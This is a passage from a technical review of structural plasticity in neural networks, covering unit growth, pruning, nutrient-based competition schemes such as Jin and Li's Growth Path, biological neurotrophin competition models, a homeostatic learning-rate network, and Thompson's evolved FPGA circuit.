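Some later researchers have kept plasticity without replacing any units. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) adds a training term that discourages each layer from stretching or shrinking the signals that pass through it, and this can revive dead units.

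Replacing units doesn't always help. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested continual backpropagation on a set of simulated movement tasks, where it generally did no better than the learning method it was added to. The researchers suggest that the networks could still learn well enough and that keeping what they had learned was the harder problem.

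In *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) started with a small part of a network switched on and activated more units in stages. The new units were soon about as active as the older ones, but they received much weaker gradients, so training changed them less. Lillo and Cheney call these units "forward-active yet backward-starved".

Despite this handicap, the growing network did best in a test with 100 kinds of object. It reached 54.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.2 per cent for a network that started at full size and lost units, and 49.7 per cent for one that never changed. Strengthening the gradients of new units did not generally raise accuracy. However, growth throughout a deeper network made later learning harder. When the researchers reshuffled the labels and allowed 2,400 steps of retraining, the network that had grown reached 41.9 per cent,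 the pruned one 46.2 per cent and the unchanged one 51.3 per cent. They conclude that new units need enough time to become useful before the task changes again.

New units in continual backpropagation must have a similar problem, although Lillo and Cheney did not test that method. The outgoing weights of these units start at zero, so at first no gradient reaches their incoming weights. The maturity threshold protects the units from replacement, but it doesn't strengthen their gradient.

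### Removing small weights

Pruning makes a network smaller by removing units or connections, often those with the smallest weights. Lillo and Cheney score each unit by the average size of its incoming weights and remove the lowest-scoring units in several rounds, with more training in between. Their program keeps a removed unit's weights in memory and only multiplies its activation by zero.

A small weight can still matter, especially in a recurrent network, where signals travel in loops. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) therefore tested a rule that uses both a connection's weight and the activity of the two units it links. The rule treats a positive connection as probably redundant if the activity of its two units rises and falls together, because they must also share information by other routes. It gives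 each connection a probability of survival and strengthens the survivors to compensate. For example, a connection with a weight of 0.2 and a 25 per cent chance of survival is either removed or strengthened to 0.8.

The researchers tested this rule on networks trained for eight tasks involving memory, timing and sequences. When 80 per cent of the connections were removed without retraining, networks pruned by weight size performed at or near chance, while those pruned by the new rule kept a significant part of their ability. The rule needs no measure of how well the network does its task, which Senthil and Chaudhuri consider important because a brain probably has no such measure when it prunes its synapses.

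### Local rules for birth and death

Two recent methods add and remove units during training, using measurements from inside the network. *Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity* (Jia and Zhou, 2025) describes a program that tracks how training changes each connection. If the changes keep switching direction, the program inserts a new unit alongside the connection. It also deletes some weak connections that have stopped changing, then removes any hidden unit left with no inputs or no outputs.

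*FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) measures each unit's flux, the change in its average activation from one batch of examples to the next. A unit whose flux stays high splits in two. The new unit copies the incoming weights with small random changes, and the two units share the original outgoing weights equally. The program removes units whose flux and activity both stay low.

Kazanskii trained networks to classify pictures of clothing, starting them with 20, 40, 80 or 160 units. For each starting size, the average final size was between 51 and 62 units. Networks that started with 20 units gained about 512 and lost about 471 during learning. Kazanskii did not specify a final size, but it depended largely on the threshold chosen for splitting units. Raising that threshold from 0.15 to 0.45 reduced the average final size from about 155 units to 20.

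Kazanskii also tested how much it matters which units the program removes. In two versions, the program shuffled one of the measurements among the units before choosing which to remove, so a unit could be removed because of another unit's measurement.

| How the program chose units to remove | Final accuracy | Final number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Low flux and low activity | 86.97% | 61.6 |
| Same rule, activity values shuffled | 86.92% | 51.2 |
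| Same rule, flux values shuffled | 86.68% | 55.0 |
| At random | 85.79% | 85.2 |

Shuffling either measurement made little difference to accuracy. Removing units at random hurt accuracy more, so choosing units by at least one unshuffled measurement seems to help. Kazanskii did not test shuffling both at once, and that test would have shown more clearly whether each unit's own record matters.

### Deletion is not starvation

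In these methods, the program removes a unit because of its score, whereas a neuron in the neck that gets too little nerve growth factor dies because its own chemistry depends on it. Units in continual backpropagation need no supply of anything, not even a number like the nutrient in Jin and Li's network. Lack of gradient doesn't endanger Lillo and Cheney's "starved" units either, since a unit that receives no gradient keeps its weights.

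The units also do nothing to avoid removal. Gradient training lowers the network's loss, which does not include a unit's utility, so any increase in utility is a side effect. Extra nerve growth factor saves neurons, but doubling every unit's utility would not save any units, because the program replaces mature units at a fixed rate and always picks those with the lowest utility.

The designer chooses the utility score to benefit the whole network and can change it when it stops serving that purpose. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) changed it for units whose activation always lies between −1 and 1. Under the original formula, a unit stuck near 1 gets a high score because it is strongly active, but it can hardly learn any more. The researchers therefore redefined utility to favour units further from the limits. The same unit might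 survive under one formula but not the other.

Removal from outside has a counterpart in the brain. Kazanskii notes that microglia, the brain's immune cells, help eliminate synapses during development, and that which ones disappear depends partly on neural activity. This is a better biological comparison for pruning than trophic competition, but it involves the loss of connections, and the neurons on either side usually survive.

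Kazanskii limits the analogy between FlowGenesis and the brain to "adaptive structural regulation rather than a shared biological mechanism". He points out that new neurons come from precursor cells, whereas FlowGenesis splits existing units, and that synaptic pruning removes connections, whereas FlowGenesis can remove whole units. Jia and Zhou stress that they set their thresholds by hand and still train the weights by ordinary gradient methods, so they don't claim that their rules would work with the more local kinds of learning found in brains.

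Jia and Zhou's network nevertheless most closely resembles the embryo, because a unit that loses all its outgoing connections disappears, much as a young neuron usually dies when experimenters remove its target. But nothing the unit received from its target had been keeping it in the network. When they switched off all removal in a pole-balancing task, the network gained about 1,891 hidden units instead of 24, and its final performance was almost the same.

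## Neurons that compete for a nutrient

In a few artificial networks, units disappear because they run short of a shared supply. The idea comes from young neurons, which compete for survival factors. By the late 1990s, neuroscientists had described that competition in equations, which show that scarcity alone doesn't determine how many competitors survive.

### When one axon wins and when several stay

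At birth, axons from several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre. Over the next few weeks all but one of these axons withdraw, according to van Ooyen's *Competition in the development of nerve connections* (2001). The losing neurons survive and keep their branches on other fibres. Robinson's *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions* (2012) describes an experiment in which Stephen Turney and Jeff Lichtman used a laser to remove the axon that seemed about to win. The expected loser then took over the junction, so its withdrawal would have depended on its rival and not just on its own weakness.

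It is less clear what the axons compete for. According to Van Ooyen, they may compete for a survival factor from the muscle or for space on the fibre, or they may attack one another directly. Mice that make too much of one survival factor, GDNF, keep several axons on each fibre for about two weeks longer than normal. This supports the idea that axons compete for a survival factor, although GDNF may not be the one that normally determines which axon wins.

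Van Ooyen and Willshaw (1997), in *Competition amongst neurons for neurotrophins*, built a model of it. Neurotrophins are a family of survival factors that includes nerve growth factor. The central assumption is that an axon that captures neurotrophin grows more of the receptors that capture it, for example by adding branches. The full model, from *Competition for neurotrophic factor in the development of nerve connections* (1999), follows the concentration *L* of neurotrophin around the target, the number *R* of free receptors on each axon, and the number *C* of receptors that hold neurotrophin:

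$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \sigma - \delta L - \frac{1}{v}\sum_i (k_a L R_i - k_d C_i)$$

$$\frac{dC_i}{dt} = (k_a L R_i - k_d C_i) - \rho\, C_i$$

$$\frac{dR_i}{dt} = \varphi_i - \gamma R_i - (k_a L R_i - k_d C_i)$$

The target releases neurotrophin at the rate *σ*, and some of it breaks down at the rate *δ*. The expression in brackets is the amount that axon *i* captures, minus the amount that comes loose again, and *v* is the volume of the surrounding space. Occupied receptors break down at the rate *ρ* and free ones at the rate *γ*. The axon adds new receptors at the rate *φ*, which follows its success in capturing neurotrophin with a delay *τ* of some days:

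$$\tau\,\frac{d\varphi_i}{dt} = f(C_i) - \varphi_i, \qquad f(C) = \frac{\alpha\, C^m}{K^m + C^m}$$

Here *α* is the fastest possible growth, and *K* is the number of occupied receptors at which growth reaches half of *α*. All the constants except *σ*, *δ* and *v* can differ from axon to axon. The outcome depends on the shape of *f*.

Suppose first that *m* is 1 and *K* is very large, so that growth is proportional to the number of occupied receptors. Setting all the rates of change to zero then gives a single concentration at which an axon neither grows nor shrinks:

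$$L^* = \frac{\gamma\,(k_d + \rho)}{k_a\,(\alpha/K - \rho)} = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Van Ooyen and Willshaw call *β* the axon's competitive strength. If axon A has a strength of 2 and axon B a strength of 1.25, A needs a neurotrophin concentration of 0.5 to avoid shrinking and B needs 0.8. Above 0.8, both axons grow and take up more neurotrophin, which lowers the concentration. Below 0.8, B shrinks while A keeps growing, until B is gone and the concentration is 0.5. Extra neurotrophin doesn't prevent B's loss, because A grows until the concentration is back at 0.5. Van Ooyen therefore considers it too simple to say that axons compete because the target makes too little neurotrophin. If the target releases so little that the concentration would stay below 0.5 even with no axons present, A withdraws as well. Van Ooyen and Willshaw suggest that such a complete loss of connections may happen in ageing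 and disease.

Several axons can coexist if their growth levels off. With a smaller *K*, an axon that already has many occupied receptors gains little from a few more, so it stops growing while there is still enough neurotrophin for others. In this case, more axons survive when the target releases more neurotrophin.

If *m* is 2, the growth curve is S-shaped, and an axon with few receptors hardly grows. An established axon can then hold off a stronger newcomer. In one simulation, two axons with *α* set to 400 and 300 started with few receptors, and only one survived. Van Ooyen and Willshaw then imitated a nerve block, which silences the axons, by setting both values to 250. This time both axons survived, and they remained after the original values were restored. Experimenters have also found that several axons can remain on a muscle fibre after a long nerve block ends.

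The model can thus reproduce several outcomes, but partly because van Ooyen and Willshaw could choose among several growth curves. They acknowledge that experimenters need to measure the real curve, for instance by counting an axon's receptors at different concentrations of neurotrophin. In *Development of nerve connections under the control of neurotrophic factors*, van Ooyen and Willshaw (2000) also found that their equations have the same form as the ones population biologists use for species that share a food. In those terms, A starves B out because A can survive on less food.

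### Taking a share

Elliott and Shadbolt (1998), in *Competition for Neurotrophic Factors*, developed a second line of models, aimed at the visual system. In their version, the axons use up everything the target releases at each step, and each takes a share:

$$u_i = r\,\frac{s_i\, g(a_i)\, q_i}{\sum_j s_j\, g(a_j)\, q_j}, \qquad \frac{ds_i}{dt} = \varepsilon\,(u_i - s_i)$$

*r* is the amount released, *s* the number of synapses an axon has on the target, and *q* the number of receptors per synapse. The function *g* increases with the axon's electrical activity *a*. An axon gains synapses if it takes up more neurotrophin than it needs to support those it has, and otherwise loses some. An axon with more synapses takes up a larger share, so a small lead in synapses tends to grow.

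If uptake depends strongly enough on activity, only the more active axon survives. But the target also releases some neurotrophin regardless of what the axons do, and if this constant release exceeds a critical level, both axons survive. Elliott and Shadbolt apply the result to ocular dominance columns, stripes of the visual cortex that respond mainly to one eye. These columns fail to form when experimenters infuse extra neurotrophin into the cortex, as the model would predict. Van Ooyen objects that the model lets activity increase uptake directly, whereas real activity probably does so by increasing the number of receptors or synapses.

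In *Activity-dependent growth and self-organization in a neural network model*, Kaye, Xie and colleagues tried different amounts of neurotrophin in a simulated network of four connected neurons. Two neurons received strong input together, and the other two received it together at other times. When each neuron had 0.5 units of neurotrophin to distribute among its incoming connections, all the connections faded. With 0.7 units, the network split into those two pairs. With 1.2 units, every connection had enough, so no lasting groups formed.

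In all these models, a losing axon just gets too little of the nutrient. *BDNF signaling in correlation-dependent structural plasticity in the developing visual system* describes how living axons can also receive a signal to withdraw. In nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, an unprocessed form of neurotrophin binds to a different receptor on the losing axon and makes it retract. In the part of the visual system that this research examined, the losing axons' synapses weaken and their branches grow and change more, but the axons don't retract or die.

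### Units that die if they cannot fire

The models of nerve growth explain where connections end up, but their networks don't learn to do anything. Peng and Braun (2015), in *Developing neural networks with neurons competing for survival*, asked whether competition for survival alone could produce learning. In their network, a unit fires only when more than one of its inputs is active at the same time. A unit that can't fire for some time degenerates and dies, so each unit must gain incoming connections that let it fire to survive.

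Suppose the network is given images of handwritten digits. Two neighbouring points in a vertical stroke are often dark together, so a unit connected to both fires regularly, while a unit connected to two points that are never dark together stays silent and dies. The surviving units respond to patterns that recur in the input. They supply activity to the next layer, where units survive by responding to recurring combinations of those patterns. The network grows only as far as there are recurring patterns for its units to respond to, and the activity of the sensory input limits how much the whole network can support.

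In Peng and Braun's simulations, higher layers came to represent more abstract features, although the network had no error signal or fitness function. When Peng and Braun tested it on a task with known correct answers, its performance was "not competitive". This is unsurprising, because a unit could fire constantly in response to a common pattern that is no use for the task, such as the blank margin of every picture.

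Chintaluri and Vogels suggest that a neuron's spikes may help keep it alive as well as carry signals. Firing does both in Peng and Braun's small network, which in this respect is closer to a living neuron than most of the larger models are. However, a rule in the program links firing to survival, whereas in a living neuron the link would follow from the chemistry of ATP.

Other researchers have made program parts compete for money. In John Holland's bucket brigade, which Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, rules bid for the right to act, and the winners pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them. A rule that helps bring about a later reward can therefore earn part of it, and bankrupt rules disappear. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, has stricter property rights and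 conserves money in every transaction. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) let agents with more than ten times their starting capital create altered copies of themselves, and removed agents that fell below their starting capital. The agents learned to copy stacks of up to 200 coloured blocks, but when the rules allowed them to create money, the system exploited that instead. Kwee and colleagues had trouble stabilising a later version of Hayek. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) have revived the idea with agents that run on a language model, pay rent and disappear when they go into debt. In the best run, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, but the average was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent that the same language model scores alone and without restrictions.

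### The Growth Path

Jin and Li's network, from November 2026, applies this kind of competition to the units of an ordinary network during gradient training. In the market models, money comes from rewards, so it depends on how well the agents do. Jin and Li instead distribute a fixed amount of a nutrient without using the loss, the correct answers or the gradients.

Each hidden unit has two roles, which Jin and Li call its Task Path and its Growth Path. The Task Path is everything an ordinary unit does. For the Growth Path, the program keeps a running average of the unit's activation and a number called its nutrient level. Every 100 training updates, the program sends out a budget *B* of nutrient, divided equally among the output units. Each output passes its nutrient down to the units below in proportion to how much it uses them, and they pass it on to the next layer in the same way. The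 intake of unit *i* is

$$n_i = \sum_j \sigma_j\,\frac{\bar a_i\,|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k \bar a_k\,|W_{kj}|}$$

where *σ*ⱼ is the nutrient that unit *j* in the layer above has to pass down, *ā*ᵢ is unit *i*'s average activation, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight between them. As in Elliott and Shadbolt's model, each competitor gets a share and the shares use up the whole supply. Jin and Li took the formula from methods for explaining a network's answers, which trace a result back to the inputs that contributed to it.

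For a small example, take a budget of 3, two outputs that emit 1.5 each, and a layer of three hidden units.

| Unit | Average activation | Absolute weights to outputs 1 and 2 | Nutrient from output 1 | Nutrient from output 2 | Intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 1.97 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Output 1 uses the first unit twice as much as the second, so it divides its 1.5 into 1.0 and 0.5. Output 2 has equally strong connections to the second and third units, but the third is almost inactive, so nearly all of the nutrient goes to the second. The intakes add up to 3, as they do in every layer of a deeper network, so a unit can gain only what others in its layer lose. Even a very active unit gets little if the units that use it get little themselves.

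A single check can't kill a unit, because each check moves its nutrient level only about 2.6 per cent of the way towards the latest intake, with the settings Jin and Li used for most experiments. A unit dies when its level is below 0.05 and may divide when it is above 1.5. If the three levels in the example start at 1 and the intakes stay as they are, the second unit's level passes 1.5 after about 2,700 updates. The program prevents new units from dying or dividing for their first 3,750 updates, so the second unit divides when that period ends. The third unit takes about 14,500 updates to starve.

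### Division, death and sleep

When a unit divides, the parent stays and the program creates a child in the same layer. An inheritance ratio *λ* determines how much the child takes from its parent:

$$w_c = \lambda\,(w_p + \text{noise}) + (1-\lambda)\,w_0, \qquad W_{cj} = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,W_{pj}$$

Here *w* is the incoming weights, and *w*₀ is a new random set. The parent loses the outgoing weights *W* that the child receives, along with the same fraction of its nutrient level. With *λ* at 0.5, the child's incoming weights are half inherited and half new, and it gets a quarter of the parent's outgoing weights. While the child is protected, it learns three times as fast as older units, which is meant to help it become useful before it has to compete.

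In the example, suppose that the child is as active as its parent and nothing else changes. After the third unit dies, the first unit's intake is still 1.0, the parent's is 1.5 and the child's is 0.5. The parent no longer exceeds the threshold, so the layer is stable.

In Van Ooyen and Willshaw's model of competition between axons, an axon that captures neurotrophin grows more receptors and can then capture even more, which is why one axon may take all of it. In Jin and Li's network, by contrast, a well-fed unit divides instead of becoming better at attracting nutrient, and dividing reduces its intake. The rule therefore tends to spread nutrient among many units.

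The budget roughly sets the size of each layer, because units in a crowded layer take in less on average and more of them starve. Every established unit has a level of at least 0.05 and the total can't exceed *B*, so a budget of 100 can support at most 2,000 established units. In practice, layers with that budget settled at about 200.

Death erases whatever a unit has learned, even if the network will need it again. Jin and Li therefore tested a version in which starving units from an already trained network become dormant. The program stores them unchanged and stops using them in calculations. At each check, it works out what each dormant unit would receive if it came back:

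$$\hat n_d = \sum_j \sigma_j\,\frac{\hat a_d\,|W_{dj}|}{\sum_k \bar a_k\,|W_{kj}| + \hat a_d\,|W_{dj}|}$$

Here *â* is the activation that the dormant unit would have had on the latest batch of training examples. The unit wakes if the result is at least the average intake in its layer. If the third unit in the example had become dormant instead of dying, and new pictures would give it an activation of 3, it would receive 1.5 × 3 / (1 + 3) = 1.125. The average intake of the three active units is 1, so the unit would wake.

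### Shrinking a trained network

Jin and Li's main experiment simulates putting a general network to narrower use. A network with three layers of 300 units first learned 500 tasks, each with one of five kinds of small picture: digits, letters, old Japanese characters, clothing, and a set with scrambled pixels. Over the next 1,500 tasks, digits and letters were common, Japanese characters appeared in one task out of 20, and the other two kinds never appeared. They switched on the Growth Path at the start of this second phase, with a budget smaller than the number of units in a layer.

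They ran every experiment with both plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The first row of the table gives the ordinary network's accuracy, and the other rows show how many percentage points more or less accurate each network was. Compute is the number of weights and biases in use, compared with the ordinary network. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

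| Network | Adam: compute | Adam: common pictures | Adam: rare pictures | SGD: compute | SGD: common pictures | SGD: rare pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.92% | 72.41% | 100% | 96.15% | 87.84% |
| Growth Path, budget 100 | 60% | +1.16 | +4.3 | 77% | +0.31 | −1.5 |
| Growth Path, budget 50 | 24% | +1.01 | +0.8* | 31% | −0.05* | −5.0 |
| Growth Path, budget 25 | 12% | +0.54 | −3.5 | 15% | −0.85 | −11.7 |
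| With dormancy, budget 100 | 71% | +1.20 | +8.1 | 85% | +0.31 | −0.3* |
| With dormancy, budget 50 | 31% | +1.04 | +5.4 | 39% | +0.04* | −2.8 |

With Adam, the network became much smaller and also more accurate on the common pictures. With SGD, it could shrink until it used about a third of its original compute without losing accuracy on the common pictures, but it became less accurate on the rare ones.

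Much of the contrast comes from the ordinary networks. Late in the experiment, 30, 94 and 92 per cent of the units in the three layers of the ordinary Adam network were inactive, compared with 9, 60 and 35 per cent with SGD. The Adam network had also forgotten much of what it had learned about Japanese characters. Jin and Li suggest that the Growth Path mostly repairs waste that Adam causes, though they haven't tested this explanation. The table fits it, since even the best Adam network scores about a point lower than the ordinary SGD network on common pictures. Someone free to choose the training method would do better to use SGD without the Growth Path, unless compute mattered more than accuracy.

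To test whether it mattered which units died, Jin and Li repeated the runs with the same number of deaths and divisions at the same times but chose the units at random. With Adam, this removed the whole gain on common pictures. With SGD, the nutrient rule beat random choice by only 0.02 points with a budget of 100 and 0.27 points with a budget of 50.

They also trained networks of the reduced size from scratch on all 2,000 tasks. With SGD and about 31 per cent of the compute, such a network lost 2.1 points on the rare pictures, compared with 5.0 for the Growth Path, which had extra units and then lost them. But the network trained from scratch did worse on the common pictures, and anyone using this approach would have to know the right size in advance.

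Dormancy helped in every setting where Jin and Li compared it with death, and dormant units woke mainly when they were relevant. With Adam, a task with Japanese characters woke 122 to 151 units, while a task with common pictures woke three to eight, although the program had no information about the kind of task. Dormancy doesn't save memory, however, since the stored network was 1.1 to 1.8 times as large as the original.

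### Eight hundred changing tasks

Jin and Li also trained networks from scratch, with the Growth Path on from the beginning. One series had 800 tasks, each using the same handwritten digits with the pixels in a new random order, so what a network had learned about the input in earlier tasks was useless. This tests whether a network loses plasticity, which continual backpropagation addresses by resetting units.

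With Adam and a starting width of 300 units per layer, accuracy with the Growth Path rose from 94.0 to 95.2 per cent, while that of an ordinary network of the same starting width fell from 93.1 to 88.6 per cent. Accuracy fell to about 91 per cent in ordinary networks matched to the sizes that the growing network reached. With random replacement it declined less, ending at 92.8 per cent. With SGD and a starting width of 100, the Growth Path started 2.1 points behind the larger of the matched ordinary networks, caught up after about 200 tasks, and finished 2.3 points ahead.

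The children in these runs inherited nothing from their parents. In a shorter test with Adam, accuracy after 200 tasks was 94.5 per cent without inheritance and 90.8 per cent with full inheritance. Every task scrambles the input again, so what a parent has learned about the old input is no use to its child. The nutrient rule still decided which units died and when new ones appeared, but the new units were not really offspring of successful ones.

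Inheritance did better in another series, in which the same kinds of picture kept returning over 2,000 tasks. The Growth Path beat ordinary networks of matched size by 0.8 to 1.6 points with Adam, but tied with them or did slightly worse with SGD. Even with Adam, random replacement produced most of the gain when children inherited from their parents, and the nutrient rule added only 0.15 to 0.53 points.

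Jin and Li used the same series to test whether the fixed budget matters. They changed the rule so that each unit received nutrient according to its own use, whatever the others received. In all 15 runs, a layer then grew to the storage limit of 768 units, after 44 to 930 tasks. With the fixed budget, layers stayed between 175 and 256 units. This is good evidence that the shared supply restrains growth, but it doesn't establish whether sharing improves accuracy, because the runs without it never finished. But a fixed budget doesn't always restrain growth enough. When Jin and Li gave the trained 300-unit network a budget of 300, it also grew to the limit in every run.

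### Useful units that starve

Jin and Li tested whether the nutrient goes to the units that matter by switching units off one at a time and measuring how much the loss rose. In the series with scrambled digits, the rank correlation between this rise and a unit's nutrient level was between 0.43 and 0.54 in runs without inheritance. Removing the quarter of the first layer with the most nutrient lowered accuracy by 21.5 points, while removing a random quarter lowered it by 5.3. Removing the quarter with the least nutrient from any layer lowered it by at most 0.65 points.

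The nutrient is therefore a fair guide to a unit's importance, given that the rule never uses the loss, but many useful units still die. After 100 tasks of the shrinking experiment, with Adam and a budget of 100, the program had removed 98 per cent of the units that made no difference to anything, 67 per cent of those that mattered most for the kinds of picture that had disappeared, and 44 per cent of those that mattered most for the common kinds. By the end, it had removed about 70 per cent of the units that mattered most for the common kinds. Jin and Li think the network stays accurate because parents with plenty of nutrient pass on part of what they have learned to the replacements.

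Dormant units have trouble recovering after they wake. They typically receive about a tenth of the nutrient that the wake test predicted, and 36 to 58 per cent are below the death threshold again when their protection ends. This is probably because the test uses a unit's current activation, whereas normal routing uses its running average, which dates from when it was starving. In the earlier example, the third unit would wake on a predicted intake of 1.125 but at first receive only about 0.03, because its old average was 0.02.

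All the experiments used networks with three hidden layers and greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, and each comparison had five runs. Jin and Li did not compare their method with other ways of growing, pruning or resetting networks, and they don't know whether large models waste units the way their Adam networks did. The savings are also counted in weights and biases. Each update took about 1.2 times as long in a network with the Growth Path as in an ordinary network with the same number of active units.

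### What the nutrient is

The neurotrophic hypothesis inspired Jin and Li, but they don't present the Growth Path as a model of it. The two are most alike in how nutrient is supplied, since each unit gets its nutrient from the units it serves and starves if it serves none. In this sense the units have to work to survive, as Daniel Dennett thinks real neurons do.

But the units in Jin and Li's network do not consume any nutrient. A hidden unit with an intake of 1.97 passes all 1.97 to the layer below, so every layer receives the same total. A neuron, by contrast, eventually breaks down the nerve growth factor it takes up, and even the plant cells in Biomaker lose some of their nutrients at every step. A unit's nutrient level records how much other units have recently used that unit, but the nutrient does not fuel anything inside it.

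A low nutrient level therefore does not impair a unit. A unit with a level of 0.06 calculates its activation exactly as it would with a level of 6, until the level falls below 0.05 and the program deletes it. If someone paused the program and changed the level from 0.04 to 1, the unit would escape deletion but would work no better than before. A living neuron without its growth factor, by contrast, declines well before it dies. The unit actually runs on memory and arithmetic, and it gets as much of both at a low nutrient level as at a high one.

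A starving unit also does nothing to obtain more nutrient. Any rise in its intake is a side effect, as with the utility score in continual backpropagation. Peng and Braun's units are more lifelike in this respect because they have to find connections that keep them firing.

Of the six features, the Growth Path comes closest to the second, that something is at stake for each unit. The program can delete a single unit because of what that unit has been doing, while the rest of the network continues. The unit stands to lose its place in the calculation, but it has no mechanism for keeping that place.

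Jin and Li's networks are further from reproducing the fourth feature, a standard of survival that no designer chose. The nutrient rule doesn't use the loss, but Jin and Li tried various settings for the rule, including the thresholds, and kept those that gave the most accurate networks in trial runs. A unit starves at 0.05 because networks with that threshold did well at recognising pictures.

A starved unit can lie dormant in storage for a thousand tasks and return with every weight unchanged. A living neuron deprived of nerve growth factor has no such dormant state, and many neurons cannot survive even a day without the factor.

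## Systems whose own upkeep depends on what they do

In Jin and Li's network, a starving unit works as well as a well-fed one until the program deletes it. In an animal, the state of the body affects how well the brain works. Someone who hasn't eaten all day may find it hard to concentrate, even on finding food. A few artificial systems have a similar loop, in which their actions change the conditions they run on. Others depend on one particular piece of material, as brains do, or contain living neurons.

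### A network that changes its own learning rate

Organisms keep internal conditions such as temperature within survivable limits, a process biologists call homeostasis. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio regards feelings as the mental expression of these conditions. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to give a neural network something similar to homeostasis. They object that earlier designers merely labelled some number "homeostatic" and programmed the system to keep it within a range. In their own network, the number is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, so a bad value makes the network learn badly.

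The network has two hidden layers, with 80 and 60 units, and classifies pictures of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 can lower its learning rate, and the digits 5 to 9 can raise it. At regular intervals, for example every 100 pictures, the program decides whether to accept the effect of the current digit:

1. The network guesses which digit is in the picture. Suppose that it guesses seven and that the learning rate is 0.005.
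2. A seven would raise the rate by a fixed step of 0.0005, to 0.0055.
3. The program simulates training on the last 100 labelled pictures at each of the two rates and compares the resulting accuracy.
4. If the new rate gives higher accuracy, the network "ingests" the digit and the rate changes. Otherwise it rejects the digit and the rate stays the same.

Man and colleagues tested this by periodically picking two digits at random and swapping their labels, so that every zero might count as a nine, for example. Each swap also reversed the two digits' effects on the learning rate. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse at up to about ten swaps per pass through the pictures. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 pictures, the constant network fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic one continued to improve.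 A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, gave very uneven results. The same pattern appeared with pictures of clothing.

The homeostatic network did well because its learning rate rose when the labels changed often, which let it unlearn old labels quickly, but the rate hardly fell again when the changes became less frequent. The constant rate in the comparison was 0.005, the homeostatic network's starting rate, so a higher constant rate might have closed part of the gap. Man and colleagues did not compare their method with Adam or other standard ways of adjusting step sizes.

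The paper describes the network as vulnerable because a wrong guess about a digit can lead to a wrong prediction of the digit's effect on the network. The pseudocode doesn't support this. If the network mistakes a two for a seven, the program tests a higher learning rate and, if the network accepts the digit, applies that same rate. The mistake affects which change the program tests, but the network never accepts a digit that then harms it in a way it didn't test.

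Unlike Jin and Li's nutrient level, the learning rate affects how the network works, but it never runs down by itself. A network that rejected every digit would keep the same rate forever, whereas an animal that refuses all food starves. The standard for accepting a digit is also accuracy on labels the researchers supplied, so the network has no standard of its own. Because the network is ordinary software, anyone can copy it to another computer and it will work the same way.

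### A circuit that relied on its chip

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved electronic circuits that were much harder to copy. He tested every circuit on a real chip, whereas most neuroevolution researchers test their networks in software. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his use of a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of simple logic cells that engineers can rewire by writing new settings to its memory. He used a corner of ten by ten cells, and the 1,800 bits of settings for those cells served as the genome.

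The circuit had to tell apart two electrical tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second. Ideally, its output would stay at five volts for one tone and zero for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had none and could not use parts outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times as long.

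Each test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. A circuit's fitness was proportional to

$$\Big|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} v_t \;-\; k_{10}\sum_{t\in S_{10}} v_t\,\Big|$$

where *v* is the output voltage added up over burst *t*, and *S*₁ and *S*₁₀ are the bursts of the slow and the fast tone. Thompson set the constants *k* so that a circuit which merely copied its input to its output would score zero. The population contained 50 circuits, and the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

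The best circuit in the first generation put out five volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input, and by generation 3,500 it separated the tones except for rare stray pulses, which disappeared at around generation 4,100. In between, the output had shapes that would look absurd to a designer of digital circuits. Engineers design logic gates to be either on or off, but the transistors inside them have intermediate states, and evolution could use those too.

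To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold the outputs of as many cells as possible constant without spoiling the result. Only 32 cells were left. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. Seth, discussing this work, treats the role of the power supply as established for some of the evolved circuits, but in 1997 it was only one possible explanation.

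The circuit also depended on temperature. It worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees that the chip had experienced during evolution, centred on 31 °C. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. The circuit's timing relied entirely on its own components, whose speed changes with temperature.

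Thompson expected the circuit to fail on another chip, even one of the same type, because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. He didn't test this, but he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, where the fitness of the best circuit fell by about 7 per cent. A different member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. What the circuit does therefore depends partly on the silicon underneath, as well as on the 1,800 bits.

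A loss of 7 per cent is modest, though, and the dependence may result largely from testing every circuit in one place. Thompson planned to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only designs that worked on all of them would do well. Seth reports that Thompson later tried this to overcome the temperature problem, putting chips in refrigerators.

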